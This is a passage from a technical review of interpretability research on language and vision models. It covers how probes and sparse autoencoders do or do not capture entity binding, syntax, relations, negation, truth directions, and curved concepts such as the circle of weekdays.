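Language models face the same problem with text. If a passage says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, the model has to keep track of who goes with which country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models often do this by adding matching tags, which they call binding identifiers. The activation at "France" is roughly

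f(France) + b(1)

where f(France) represents the country and b(1) is the tag for the first pair. "Alice" carries a corresponding tag for the first pair, and "Bob" and "Thailand" carry tags for the second. (The tags for people and countries can be different vectors, as long as the model can match them.) To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the country whose tag corresponds to his.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters. They estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over many passages, then used it to swap the tags on the two countries. Accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.00 on questions about the first person and from 1.00 to 0.03 on questions about the second, because the model now gave each person the other's city. Swapping the tags on the people had almost the same effect. Swapping both sets made them match again,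 and accuracy returned to 0.97 and 0.99. When they used random vectors in place of the tags, accuracy stayed at 0.97 or above.

The intervention changed the model's answers as the explanation predicted, which is stronger evidence than a probe can give. Feng and Steinhardt found the same mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but they also describe a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

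*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports something similar for models that read both images and text. The experiment used pairs of images with the same objects in the same places but with their colours exchanged. Swapping the activations at the colour words between the two images changed the model's answer, while swapping those at the word for the object had no effect. Apparently, the colour words stored where each colour appeared, and the model matched that place to the object's.

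A binding identifier is a vector added at a single position, so a dictionary could learn a feature for it. The auditor would then see one feature active on "Alice" and "France" and another on "Bob" and "Thailand". Neither would mean "lives in", and the natural labels might be "first item" and "second item". *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) makes this more plausible, since it traces binding to a part of the activation that mainly encodes the order in which things are mentioned. The relation would then be split across features that look like uninteresting information about word order.

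### Syntax as distance and direction

Grammatical relations have a direction as well as two ends. "The cat chases the mouse" and "The mouse chases the cat" contain the same words and link the same pairs, but the subject and object change places. An earlier method called the structural probe measures how closely two words are linked by

‖B(x − y)‖²

where x and y are the words' activations and B is a matrix learned from sentences with labelled grammar. Squaring produces products of the two activations, so this is a kind of quadratic probe. It cannot tell the two sentences apart, because exchanging x and y leaves the distance unchanged.

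Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, also used the direction of B(x − y). Their polar probe learns a B for which links of the same type, such as verb to subject, point along the same line and links of different types are at right angles. Exchanging the words reverses the vector, so its direction also shows which word depends on which. Whether a link exists is therefore a quadratic property of the pair, while its type can be read from the difference x − y.

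One experiment measured how well direction separates pairs of links of the same type from pairs of different types, on a scale where chance is 50 percent. The polar probe scored 95 percent, the structural probe 74 percent and the raw activations 80 percent. A polar probe trained on a language model with random weights scored 50 percent, so the result does not come from the probe alone. On Llama-2-7B, the polar probe recovered 62.9 percent of links with the correct type and direction.

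The vector x − y is not the activation at any position, so a standard dictionary never gets it as input. An auditor could train a dictionary on such differences, but would have to choose which pairs of words to subtract. The polar probe learns from known grammatical labels, but Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that a version without labels could help discover unsuspected structures.

### When a dictionary can find a relation

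A transformer can turn a relation between positions into a property of one position, which a dictionary feature can then represent. Attention compares two activations by multiplying them, as a quadratic probe does, and adds information to one of them depending on the result. The proof doesn't rule out such a feature, because the network has already done the comparison.

If the network has only given the two patches matching tags, the dictionary may find the tags, but by construction it cannot find the relation "same object". The summary token is an intermediate case. A standard feature responds on one side of a flat boundary, so a single feature can represent "red on the left and a circle on the left" but not "red and a circle in the same place, wherever that is". A dictionary would need a separate feature for each place, which would split up the concept "red circle". These are inferences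 from the forms that the probes revealed, and checking them would require a dictionary trained on the same activations.

In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) did examine dictionary features directly. They gave models sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained a linear probe on the average activation over each sentence to identify how the two words were related. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best accuracy was 98 percent for opposites and 74 percent for synonyms.

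A linear score of an average adds up separate scores for each position. If every position described only its own word, the probe could not tell whether two words were opposites. Its success therefore suggests that at least one position contained information about the relation, although the probe may also have detected words that tend to have opposites. The probe was less reliable on the direction of a relation. Reversing the words, and the correct answer with them, lowered accuracy from 0.89 to 0.65 for one of the two directions between general and specific words (such as "animal" and "dog"), and from 0.88 to 0.81 for the other.

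Diera and Scherp then looked for the relations in existing dictionaries of 32,768 features. For Llama, they chose 256 features per relation. Adding a relation's features to unrelated word pairs raised the share of pairs that the probe assigned to that relation by 66 to 79 percentage points. Removing them from related pairs changed the probe's answer from correct to incorrect in 24 to 62 percent of cases. Random sets of the same number of features had less than a tenth of the effect.

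The dictionary therefore represented these relations in fragments, but 256 is not the number of fragments. Diera and Scherp capped the number at 327 and chose the smallest option that gave at least 90 percent of the effect of all 327, so the method could not have returned a much larger number. They also measured the effects on the probe's answers, not on the text the model produces.

PolySAE changes the dictionary itself. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, argue that a decoder that only adds vectors has no good way to represent "Starbucks" as a combination of "star" and "coffee". It must either give the brand its own feature or treat it as the two words occurring together. PolySAE adds vectors for pairs and triples of features. If zᵢ and zⱼ are the strengths of star and coffee, the reconstruction includes

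zᵢdᵢ + zⱼdⱼ + zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ

where dᵢⱼ is a vector for the pair. An auditor can inspect dᵢⱼ to see what the combination adds. Across four language models, PolySAE improved probing scores by about 8 percent on average, with a similar reconstruction error. The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation with how often its two features occurred together (0.06).

PolySAE's reconstruction still depends only on the feature strengths. If a text about a star and a cup of coffee produces the same strengths as one about Starbucks, PolySAE reconstructs the same activation for both. The encoder is still linear and processes one position at a time. PolySAE can therefore describe how concepts at one position combine, but it does not compare two positions.

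### Adding relation features by supervision

*AlignSAE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reserves features for relations that the researcher names in advance. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 on made-up biographies of 1,000 people and asked it about six relations, including birth city, employer and university. Their dictionary had 10,000 ordinary features and six reserved ones. They trained the dictionary in the usual way, then added three objectives: each relation should activate its own reserved feature, the ordinary features should not duplicate the reserved ones, and the reserved features should help predict the answer.

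At layer 6, the correct reserved feature was the most active on every test question, and on 91 percent of questions with unfamiliar wording. At layer 0, it was the most active on only 24 percent of test questions. In the ordinary dictionary, each relation was spread over hundreds to thousands of features. That count includes features that are active on every question, so it probably exaggerates how widely each relation is spread.

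The reserved features could also change the model's answers. When Yang and colleagues added the direction for "university" while the model was answering a question about a birth date, the model named the person's university instead. At the best strength, such swaps produced the exact answer for the new relation 85 percent of the time. At five times that strength, success fell to 23 percent, though most of the wrong answers were still of the right type.

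Relations were easier to detect than to control. Without the objective that separates the reserved features from the ordinary ones, the right feature was still the most active on 69 percent of questions with unfamiliar wording, but only 5 percent of swaps worked. In a harder test with 20 relations and two-step questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", a linear probe identified the relations almost perfectly, but its directions were less effective for swaps than AlignSAE's.

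These results suggest that a dictionary can represent a relation when the information is available at one position. In the one-step test, the relation is the kind of fact the question asks for, and the model can store it at the end of the question, so the dictionary does not have to discover which two parts of an input belong together. Yang and colleagues also caution that the one-to-one features may come from their training objective rather than from how GPT-2 organises the information. AlignSAE needs a list of relations and labelled examples, so, like a probe, it can only monitor relations that an auditor has already thought of.

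## Intervention experiments on absent and opposite concepts

"Negation" can mean several things that a network stores in different ways. A unit can respond more strongly when a concept is missing, as when a classifier treats the lack of an engine as evidence for a bicycle. Two concepts can lie at opposite ends of one direction, as praise and criticism might. Negation can also be the word "not" in a text. A tool that handles one of these well may handle another badly. For example, a dictionary can have a clear feature for the word "not" while the label of another feature omits that engines switch it off.

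Most of the evidence comes from interventions, in which researchers change an image or an activation and measure the effect.

### A unit that responds to something missing

Hesse and colleagues define an encoded absence by comparing two versions of one input. Let x be the rest of the image, and let C be 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is not. A unit z encodes the concept's absence in that context if

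z(x, C = 1) < z(x, C = 0)

A network can build such a unit by combining an inhibiting connection with a source of positive drive. The inhibiting connection is a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept. The drive keeps the unit active when nothing inhibits it, and can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant bias. Without this drive, a unit followed by ReLU would output zero whether or not the concept was present.

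A very small network learned this arrangement when Hesse and colleagues trained it to detect whether an image contained a green pixel. Every image had 8 to 12 pixels in red, blue or a mixture of the two, which were irrelevant to the answer. One channel in the first layer responded to green and the other to red and blue. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight on the red-and-blue channel and a negative weight on the green one.

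Suppose these weights are 1 and −20, and each coloured pixel adds 1 to its channel. An image with ten red and blue pixels then scores 10 without a green pixel and 10 − 20 = −10 with one. The red and blue pixels make the first score positive, although they are irrelevant to whether the image contains green. A black image would score 0 despite having no green pixel, because this network has no bias to raise the score.

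### Why the strongest examples hide the missing concept

An auditor who looks at the image patches that most activate the "no green pixel" output will see red and blue pixels, and will probably label the output "red or blue". Looking at more of the strongest examples does not help, because a green pixel lowers the activation and keeps images containing it off the list.

Attribution methods, which divide a prediction among an image's pixels, usually have the same gap. Researchers normally use them to explain an image's own class, and images in the "no green pixel" class have no green pixel to receive attribution.

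Hesse and colleagues propose a change to each method. The first is minimisation, the search mentioned earlier for the lowest activations. The activations must be measured before the ReLU, because it outputs zero both for inputs that suppress the unit and for inputs unrelated to it. The second is to compute attributions for a class on images from other classes. In an image with a green pixel, that pixel then contributes negatively to the "no green pixel" output. Both changes revealed the green pixel in the small network.

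Computing attributions on all the other classes takes a lot of compute when there are a thousand classes, so Hesse and colleagues suggest using minimisation first and computing attributions only for the images it finds. Negative attributions can also be noise, so the team checked several cases by inserting the concept into an image and computing the attributions again.

An auditor who can examine the unit on a varied set of images will therefore misread an encoded absence rather than miss it. A tool like ACE, which uses images of only one class, can still exclude it.

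Hesse and colleagues did not test sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but their definition covers directions as well as single units, so it also applies to the score that an SAE's encoder computes for each feature before ReLU. An auditor could list the inputs with the lowest scores alongside those with the highest. However, sparse training can create encoded absences that are not in the network. In the earlier red triangle example, triangles suppressed the dictionary's "red" feature even though the network stored the two concepts independently. The auditor would have to check the network's own activations to find out whether the suppression comes from the network or the dictionary.

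### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in ordinary image classifiers. For each channel in the last layer before the classifier, they found the 100 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. They pasted a small square patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. The table gives averages over all channels for two convolutional networks (VGG19 and ResNet-50) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16).

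| Network | No patch | Random patch | Most activating patch | Least activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 3.88 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.24 |

The random patches show that covering a corner has little effect by itself. The least activating patches reduced activation much more, with a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 units in the transformer.

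Part of this drop follows from the set-up. Hesse and colleagues chose each patch because the channel gave it a very low value. In the two convolutional networks, the measured activation is an average over the whole image, so a very low value in one corner lowers the average. Almost any channel that responds to image content would pass this test.

The effect on predictions is better evidence. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues found the most important channel and pasted its eight least activating patches around the border. The prediction changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch showing another breed's face also adds evidence for that breed. When they ruled this out by preventing any unit's activation from rising, the prediction changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches.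 Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, though far fewer than the first result suggests. The test used only one channel per image, so the full effect may be larger.

The suppressing patches often came from similar classes. For example, a channel that helped the network recognise border collies responded least to patches of Leonbergers, another dog breed. However, Hesse and colleagues hand-picked three of the eight patches with the lowest responses for their illustrations, and for at least two channels, the full eight showed a mixture of concepts.

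### Neuron descriptions that contain "not"

An older method already produces descriptions that include NOT. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, marked the image regions where a neuron's activation was in its top 0.5 percent. They then searched for a combination of labelled concepts, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that covered the same regions. They scored each description by dividing the area where the two sets of regions overlap by the total area they cover together.

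Suppose a neuron is highly active on 100 pixels, 80 of which show water, and the image has 300 pixels of water in all. The description "water" scores 80/320, or 0.25. If 200 of the water pixels are blue and the neuron is highly active on none of them, "water AND NOT blue" covers only 100 pixels and scores 80/120, or 0.67. One neuron that Mu and Andreas examined got the description "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

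Longer descriptions fit better, with the average score rising from 0.059 for a single concept to 0.099 for up to ten. Mu and Andreas judged that 88 of 128 neurons had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, and 10 of those combinations had the form "A AND NOT B".

The NOT in such a description marks where the neuron is not highly active, which does not mean that the concept suppresses the neuron. A neuron that detects muddy brown water would get the same description if "muddy" were not on the list of concepts. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that followed a NOT, VGG19's average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches on the same channels. ResNet-50 showed no difference either.

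*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) outlines concepts with a model instead of human labels, but it still computes AND NOT from those outlines, so the same objection applies.

### A shortcut that survives in reverse

Encoded absences also matter when developers try to remove a shortcut. In ISIC, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version in which every benign training image had such a patch and no malignant image did. They then trained a classifier in three ways:

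- with no correction;
- with a penalty on the patch's contribution to the "benign" output;
- with a penalty on its contribution to both the "benign" and the "malignant" outputs.

The table gives accuracy on new images, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Penalty on the patch | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| "Benign" output only | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
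| Both outputs | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Penalising only the "benign" output stopped the classifier from relying heavily on the patch as evidence for "benign". But the absence of a patch could still count as evidence for "malignant", and the classifier recognised only 17 percent of malignant lesions with a patch next to them. Penalising both outputs raised this to 43 percent.

Hesse and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that the second penalty removes the bias. They base this on accuracy on images without patches, which then matches that of a classifier trained without any patches. But adding a patch still halves the corrected classifier's chance of recognising a malignant lesion, which is 88 percent without a patch. The second penalty also helped less on a vision transformer, where accuracy with the patches reversed rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

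A test on images without patches would barely have distinguished the two corrections (0.77 and 0.81).

### One axis, two features

Opposite concepts cause a different problem, because standard SAEs don't allow negative strengths. Suppose a network represents praise and criticism along one direction d of length one, with strengths from −3 for harsh criticism to 3 for high praise. If the SAE only has a feature along d, its best strength for harsh criticism is 0, which leaves a squared error of 9. Adding a second feature along −d, with strength 3, removes the error.

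One feature could cover the whole axis if the decoder also added the constant vector −3d. The feature's strength would then be 0 for harsh criticism, 3 for a neutral text and 6 for high praise. But it would be active on almost every text, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

The two-feature solution is mild fragmentation because "praise" and "criticism" are both sensible labels. The auditor just doesn't learn that they are opposite ends of the same concept.

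Such pairs occur in practice. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studied features active on more than 10 percent of all tokens. Most of those active on more than 30 percent of tokens had a partner pointing in almost exactly the opposite direction, in both the encoder and the decoder. The pattern appeared in dictionaries for both Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2, and in both JumpReLU and TopK dictionaries. Rarer features were much less likely to have such a partner.

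Opposite directions do not always have opposite meanings, however. In one text, one feature was active on facts about a casino and the opposite feature was active on the search for a buyer. In another text, the same two features separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues tested 11 such pairs by pushing the model towards one of the two features and using a language model to judge which feature's examples the continuation resembled. The judgement was inconclusive in 2 to 5 percent of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53 to 80 percent when they came from other texts. These directions may therefore indicate which of a text's topics is being discussed. An auditor who collects a feature's strongest examples from many texts would find little in common between them.

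### Allowing negative strengths

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) lets one feature represent both ends of an axis. TopK keeps the k largest scores, while AbsTopK keeps the k scores furthest from zero and preserves their signs. With scores of 2, −5, 1 and 0.5 and k = 2, TopK keeps 2 and 1, and AbsTopK keeps 2 and −5. One resulting feature was positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

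On four language models, AbsTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and JumpReLU in most settings. It was also the best at removing a misleading cue, such as gender, from a profession classifier in all eight combinations of model and layer. Zhu and colleagues report that it outperformed the others across all their tasks, but on probing, for example, it scored below TopK in two of the eight combinations.

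Better reconstruction does not show that the concepts have two ends. In the toy example, the image with fur and snow has the activation (1.4, 0.8), which scores 1.4 for fur, −0.2 for snow and −1.48 for lettering. With k = 1, TopK returns fur at 1.4, with a squared error of 0.64. AbsTopK returns only lettering, at −1.48, which lowers the error to 0.41 even though the image contains no lettering.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared the two methods again, using the same training procedure for both. The paper measured reconstruction error and the similarity between dictionaries from repeated training runs, where a similarity of 1 means identical directions.

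| Activations | Error, TopK | Error, AbsTopK | Similarity, TopK | Similarity, AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 0.447 | 0.318 | 0.606 | 0.935 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.166 | 0.177 | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | 0.217 | 0.235 | 0.836 | 0.862 |

AbsTopK was clearly better on the artificial data, but every concept in that data could be positive or negative, as AbsTopK assumes. On the two trained models, it reconstructed slightly worse than TopK, though its dictionaries were more consistent. It was also worse at removing misleading cues on Pythia-160M (0.330 against 0.381), the reverse of the earlier result. Nelson and colleagues suggest that differences in training may explain the conflicting reconstruction results. They also note that the test for misleading cues sets features to zero, which may favour TopK because a zero in TopK means that the concept is absent.

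AbsTopK would probably have had a clearer advantage if most concepts in these models had two ends. It may be most useful alongside a standard dictionary. Its features need labels for both ends, since an auditor who looks only at the highest values would misread the man–woman feature as "man".

### A feature for the word "not"

Dictionaries can represent explicit negation in language rather well. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of sentences in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese that differed only in whether the verb was negated. In existing dictionaries for three language models, they looked for features that were more active on the negated sentences. They then added or subtracted one feature's direction while each model translated a sentence.

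In Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, a single feature was enough to add or remove the negation in at least 91 percent of cases in every language. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure ranged from 57 percent (removing negation from Vietnamese) to 92 percent. The same features worked on four languages that were not used to choose them.

Nguyen and colleagues needed matched sentences to find these features, but an auditor might still recognise some of the features without such sentences. Gemma's feature is active on the negating words. Llama's is active on other words in the negated part of the sentence, so it would be harder to label. The experiments covered only translation, and only negation with an explicit word such as "not". They did not test dictionary features on prefixes such as "un-" or on verbs such as "fail" and "lack".

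A "not" feature also doesn't show what the sentence negates. In "She locked the door but did not close the window", the auditor needs to know which verb the "not" applies to, which is another binding problem.

### What "not a gas" turns into

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens after a model reads the word "not". It uses prompts of the form "An X that is not Y is a" with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and considers two explanations for how the models complete them. The model might start with all the Xs and suppress those that are Y, or it might construct a representation of "not Y" and select Xs that fit.

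Zhou and colleagues found both construction and suppression, and construction was more common. Attention first moves information about "not" to the position of Y, where a linear classifier can detect it almost perfectly by the fourth layer. Later attention layers send the result to the end of the prompt. Zhou and colleagues translated the outputs of these later layers directly into words. For "not gas", the outputs favoured "solid", and for "not in Asia" they favoured "America". In Llama, words related to "not Y" were among the most favoured in over 80 percent of the examples, and words related to Y were among the most suppressed in over 30 percent.

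They also looked for this process in an existing dictionary for Llama, inspecting about 50 features for each of roughly 20 prompts. They found interpretable features that favoured the right answers for only 8 of the prompts. In the other cases, either the features made no sense or the effect lay in the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reconstruct. The interpretable features had no visible connection to negation. For a question about operating systems that are not open source, one favoured "Windows" and ".exe". An auditor would accurately label it "Windows", but could not tell from that label that the model reached it by way of "not open source".

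A model's answers also don't reliably show how it processes negation. Six models preferred the correct answer to negated prompts only 45 to 58 percent of the time, even though adding "not" shifted their preference in the right direction in at least 95 percent of cases. Some later attention layers promoted the answer to the prompt without "not", and disabling them raised Llama's accuracy from 50.5 to 67.8 percent.

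*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) traces negation in that older model to a few attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions. Disabling these heads lowered the model's measured sensitivity to negation on the study's own sentences but raised it on a second collection, so their role may depend on the kind of sentence.

### A truth direction that reverses

Negation can also mislead an auditor who is looking for a different concept, such as truth. Several researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones, which could help detect lies. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) fitted such a direction to affirmative sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. On new affirmative sentences, a randomly chosen true one scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 98.1 percent of the time. On negated sentences,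 this happened only 7.9 percent of the time, so the direction usually scored the false sentence higher.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation includes

t·g + t·p·q

where g and q are perpendicular directions. The product t·p is 1 whenever the claim without its "not" is true. "The Sun is not a planet" is true, for example, but the claim inside it is false, so t·p is −1. The direction from false to true is g + q for affirmative sentences and g − q for negated ones. If q is longer than g, those two directions point partly in opposite ways. With lengths of 1 and 1.5, their cosine similarity is −0.38, and Vicidomini measured −0.415.

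Adding the two truth directions cancels q and leaves g, a general direction. A direction of this kind ranked negated sentences correctly 95.4 percent of the time. Vicidomini also recovered q without labelling which sentences were negated, though the method still needed pairs of true and false sentences.

Language models may not represent truth and falsehood as exact opposites. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes to find separate directions for "true" and "false" and measured how many dimensions the two span. The measure would be 1 if the directions were exact opposites and 2 if they were perpendicular. It was 1.93 for the better of two probes, so a single feature with positive and negative strengths would not capture both.

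None of these truth experiments used a dictionary. If a dictionary feature pointed along g + q, its strongest affirmative examples would all be true, and "true statement" would seem the obvious label. But the same feature would tend to be more active on the false statement "The Sun is not a star" than on the true statement "The Sun is not a planet".

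## Studies of trained models: concepts spread over many dictionary features

In several language models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found this circle using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), although each SAE feature is a single direction. Later work has asked how a dictionary handles a concept that needs more than one dimension, and whether an auditor would recognise the result.

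### The circle of weekdays

Engels and colleagues first defined when a two-dimensional pattern is one concept rather than two. They call a pattern reducible if some rotation splits it into two parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into two parts that are never active together, as the directions for different dog breeds might be. A circle is irreducible because its horizontal coordinate limits the vertical one to two values, so the coordinates are not independent, and because no straight line contains more than a few of its points.

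To find such patterns, the researchers grouped dictionary features with similar directions, because they expected a dictionary to cover a circle with many neighbouring features. They then rebuilt activations from one group at a time and looked at the shape. Three of the 1,000 groups from GPT-2 formed circles, one each for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century. All three ranked in the top 28 on an automatic score for irreducibility. Mistral 7B also had circles for weekdays and months.

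The circle can affect a model's answers. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Engels and colleagues moved the activation at the day's name to another point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has the circle but answered only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly, so a model with a clear circle can't necessarily use it for a given task.

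### Three ways to cover a curve

Bhalla and colleagues extend the linear hypothesis to such shapes. In their model, each active concept contributes a point on its own manifold:

x = m₁ + m₂ + …

For example, m₁ might be the point for Tuesday on the weekday circle, and m₂ the point for 15 degrees on a temperature curve. A concept with a single direction is the special case where the manifold is a straight ray. Bhalla and colleagues use this as a working model and do not claim that networks follow it exactly.

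Suppose the weekday circle has radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0) and the other days at equal steps around it, so that Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78). A dictionary can rebuild it in three ways:

- In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the plane and their strengths act as coordinates. Tuesday would have strengths of 0.62 and 0.78 on features along the two axes.
- In *shattering*, each feature covers its own piece of the circle. Seven features might each point at one day and stay off for the other six.
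- In *dilution*, several overlapping features are active at every point. Monday might activate four features, three of which are also active on Tuesday, and the whole group is much larger than the plane requires.

All three can reconstruct the circle well, but an auditor who reads features one at a time sees it only in fragments. Shattering does the least harm here because "Monday" and "Tuesday" are good labels, though the feature list doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. Dilution is the hardest to read because its features correspond to neither days nor coordinates.

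### When a small group of features is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove that three conditions are enough for compact capture of a manifold that fits into a flat space of k dimensions. The dictionary must contain k features that span exactly that space, any two directions in the dictionary must overlap by less than 1/(2k − 1), and the reconstruction error must be small. An idealised decoder, which searches for sparse strengths, will then rebuild the manifold from those k features alone with an error of the same order.

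These conditions are strict. For the weekday circle, k is 2, so every overlap must be below 1/3, which means any two features must be at least 70 degrees apart. In the shattered dictionary, the Monday and Tuesday features overlap by 0.62, which exceeds this limit. The idealised decoder can also use negative strengths, which a standard encoder cannot produce. With non-negative strengths, two features reach less than half of a circle centred on zero, so a standard SAE would need at least three.

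Training can also push a dictionary to spread a concept over many features. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* that the usual penalty on the sum of feature strengths favours many narrow features. Suppose a plane has four features, one for each direction along its two axes. A point at 45 degrees, at distance 1 from the origin, then needs two strengths of 0.71, a total of 1.41, while a feature pointing straight at it would need a strength of only 1. The worst total is 1.08 with eight evenly spaced features and 1.02 with sixteen, so adding features keeps lowering the penalty, but by less each time.

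When only one feature is active at a time, the number of dictionary features needed to cover a shape rises steeply with the shape's dimension. Keeping the error within 0.1 takes 32 features on a circle of radius 1 and at least 400 on an ordinary sphere of the same radius.

The proof about training concerns SAEs with that penalty. TopK SAEs lack this penalty, yet Bhalla and colleagues found dilution in them too, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation. Some evidence also makes it less likely that a real dictionary uses thousands of features for one circle, though it could still use dozens. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle. The SAEs did not tile these shapes, and adding features soon stopped helping. The points on the circles that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 also vary in distance from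 the centre.

### Forty-eight artificial shapes

To see when each regime occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations in 128 dimensions from 48 known manifolds, six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips and helices. Each test activation was the sum of points from four manifolds. The team trained TopK dictionaries of 512 features, with between 3 and 25 features active at a time.

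For each manifold, they selected the features whose directions explained most of it, using no more features than the manifold had dimensions, and measured how well those features reconstructed it. The score was highest with about four active features. Unrelated manifolds shared features when fewer were active, while with more, redundant features were active at each point and the dictionary entered dilution.

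Even the best setting was probably a compromise. Each manifold needs one to four dimensions, about 2.6 on average, so capturing four manifolds at once would take about ten active features, which is more than a dictionary limited to four can provide. The test was also easier than a real model in one respect, because the 48 manifolds need only 126 dimensions in total and could all have fitted into the 128 available without overlapping.

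### Curves in Llama 3.1 8B

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE (standard, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. They collected activations from prompts that varied one concept, such as age in "They are 34 years old", and again tested how many features it takes to rebuild each manifold.

On average across the SAEs and manifolds, reconstruction kept improving as the team allowed more features, and levelled off only when the number of features was well above the manifold's dimension. Individual features reconstructed local, heavily overlapping pieces of a curve. Changing the type of SAE did not remove this dilution.

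*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, Goodfire's plain-language account of its study, gives an example from the temperature curve. A feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end, and another labelled "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments" at the other. Both labels are reasonable, but neither suggests that the model has a continuous temperature scale.

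The dictionaries divided years among features differently. Most had features for the final digit, active every ten years (1907, 1917, 1927 and so on), as well as features for the decade. An auditor would need both to work out the year. This pattern may come partly from the way Llama 3 splits text. It divides numbers into groups of at most three digits, so "1917" becomes "191" and "7", and the team recorded the activation at the "7".

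Different dictionaries also divide the same curve in different places. When Bhalla and colleagues compared the SAEs, individual features matched poorly, but the SAEs agreed well on where their features jointly placed points on a manifold. This may explain some of the instability mentioned earlier, where two SAEs trained on the same data share fewer than half their features.

### A ring or seven separate states

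The weekday circle may not be continuous. Bhalla and colleagues took the smooth change in Llama's output between Wednesday and Thursday as evidence that the model uses the curve. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found that the smoothness depends on the layer. When they moved an activation around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of the same model, the output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. When they did the same at layer 28, close to the output, the output changed more smoothly.

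Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that the model might store between the days. They tested the time of day because Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Monday" shifts the activation towards Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but for clock times it was at most 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted the activation about as much. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a train's departure time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance outside the circle, along the direction from early to late, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

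When a sentence left the day uncertain, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre but stayed in line with one of the two days, so they did not fill the gaps either. The team then examined about 33,000 excerpts of ordinary web text that ended in a weekday. After they removed the shift that context gave to all seven days alike, the activations formed seven clusters.

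If weekdays are seven separate states, a dictionary with one feature for each day describes them well, and the auditor loses only their order. This result may not hold for temperature, age or colour, because weekdays are already discrete. Gupta and colleagues left continuous concepts for later work. Repeating the early-layer test on temperature would show whether its curve is continuous, as Bhalla and colleagues assume.

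### Putting the fragments back together

An auditor who does not know which manifolds exist has to work out which features belong together. Engels and colleagues used the similarity of directions, but features on opposite sides of a circle point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues look at when features are active instead. They set sᵢ to 1 when feature i is on and −1 when it is off, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

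p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often feature i is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between features i and j after accounting for all the others. It is positive if the two tend to be active together, as in compact capture, and negative if they tend not to be, as in shattering. The method groups features with strong couplings of either sign, then checks whether the activation strengths in each group form a low-dimensional shape.

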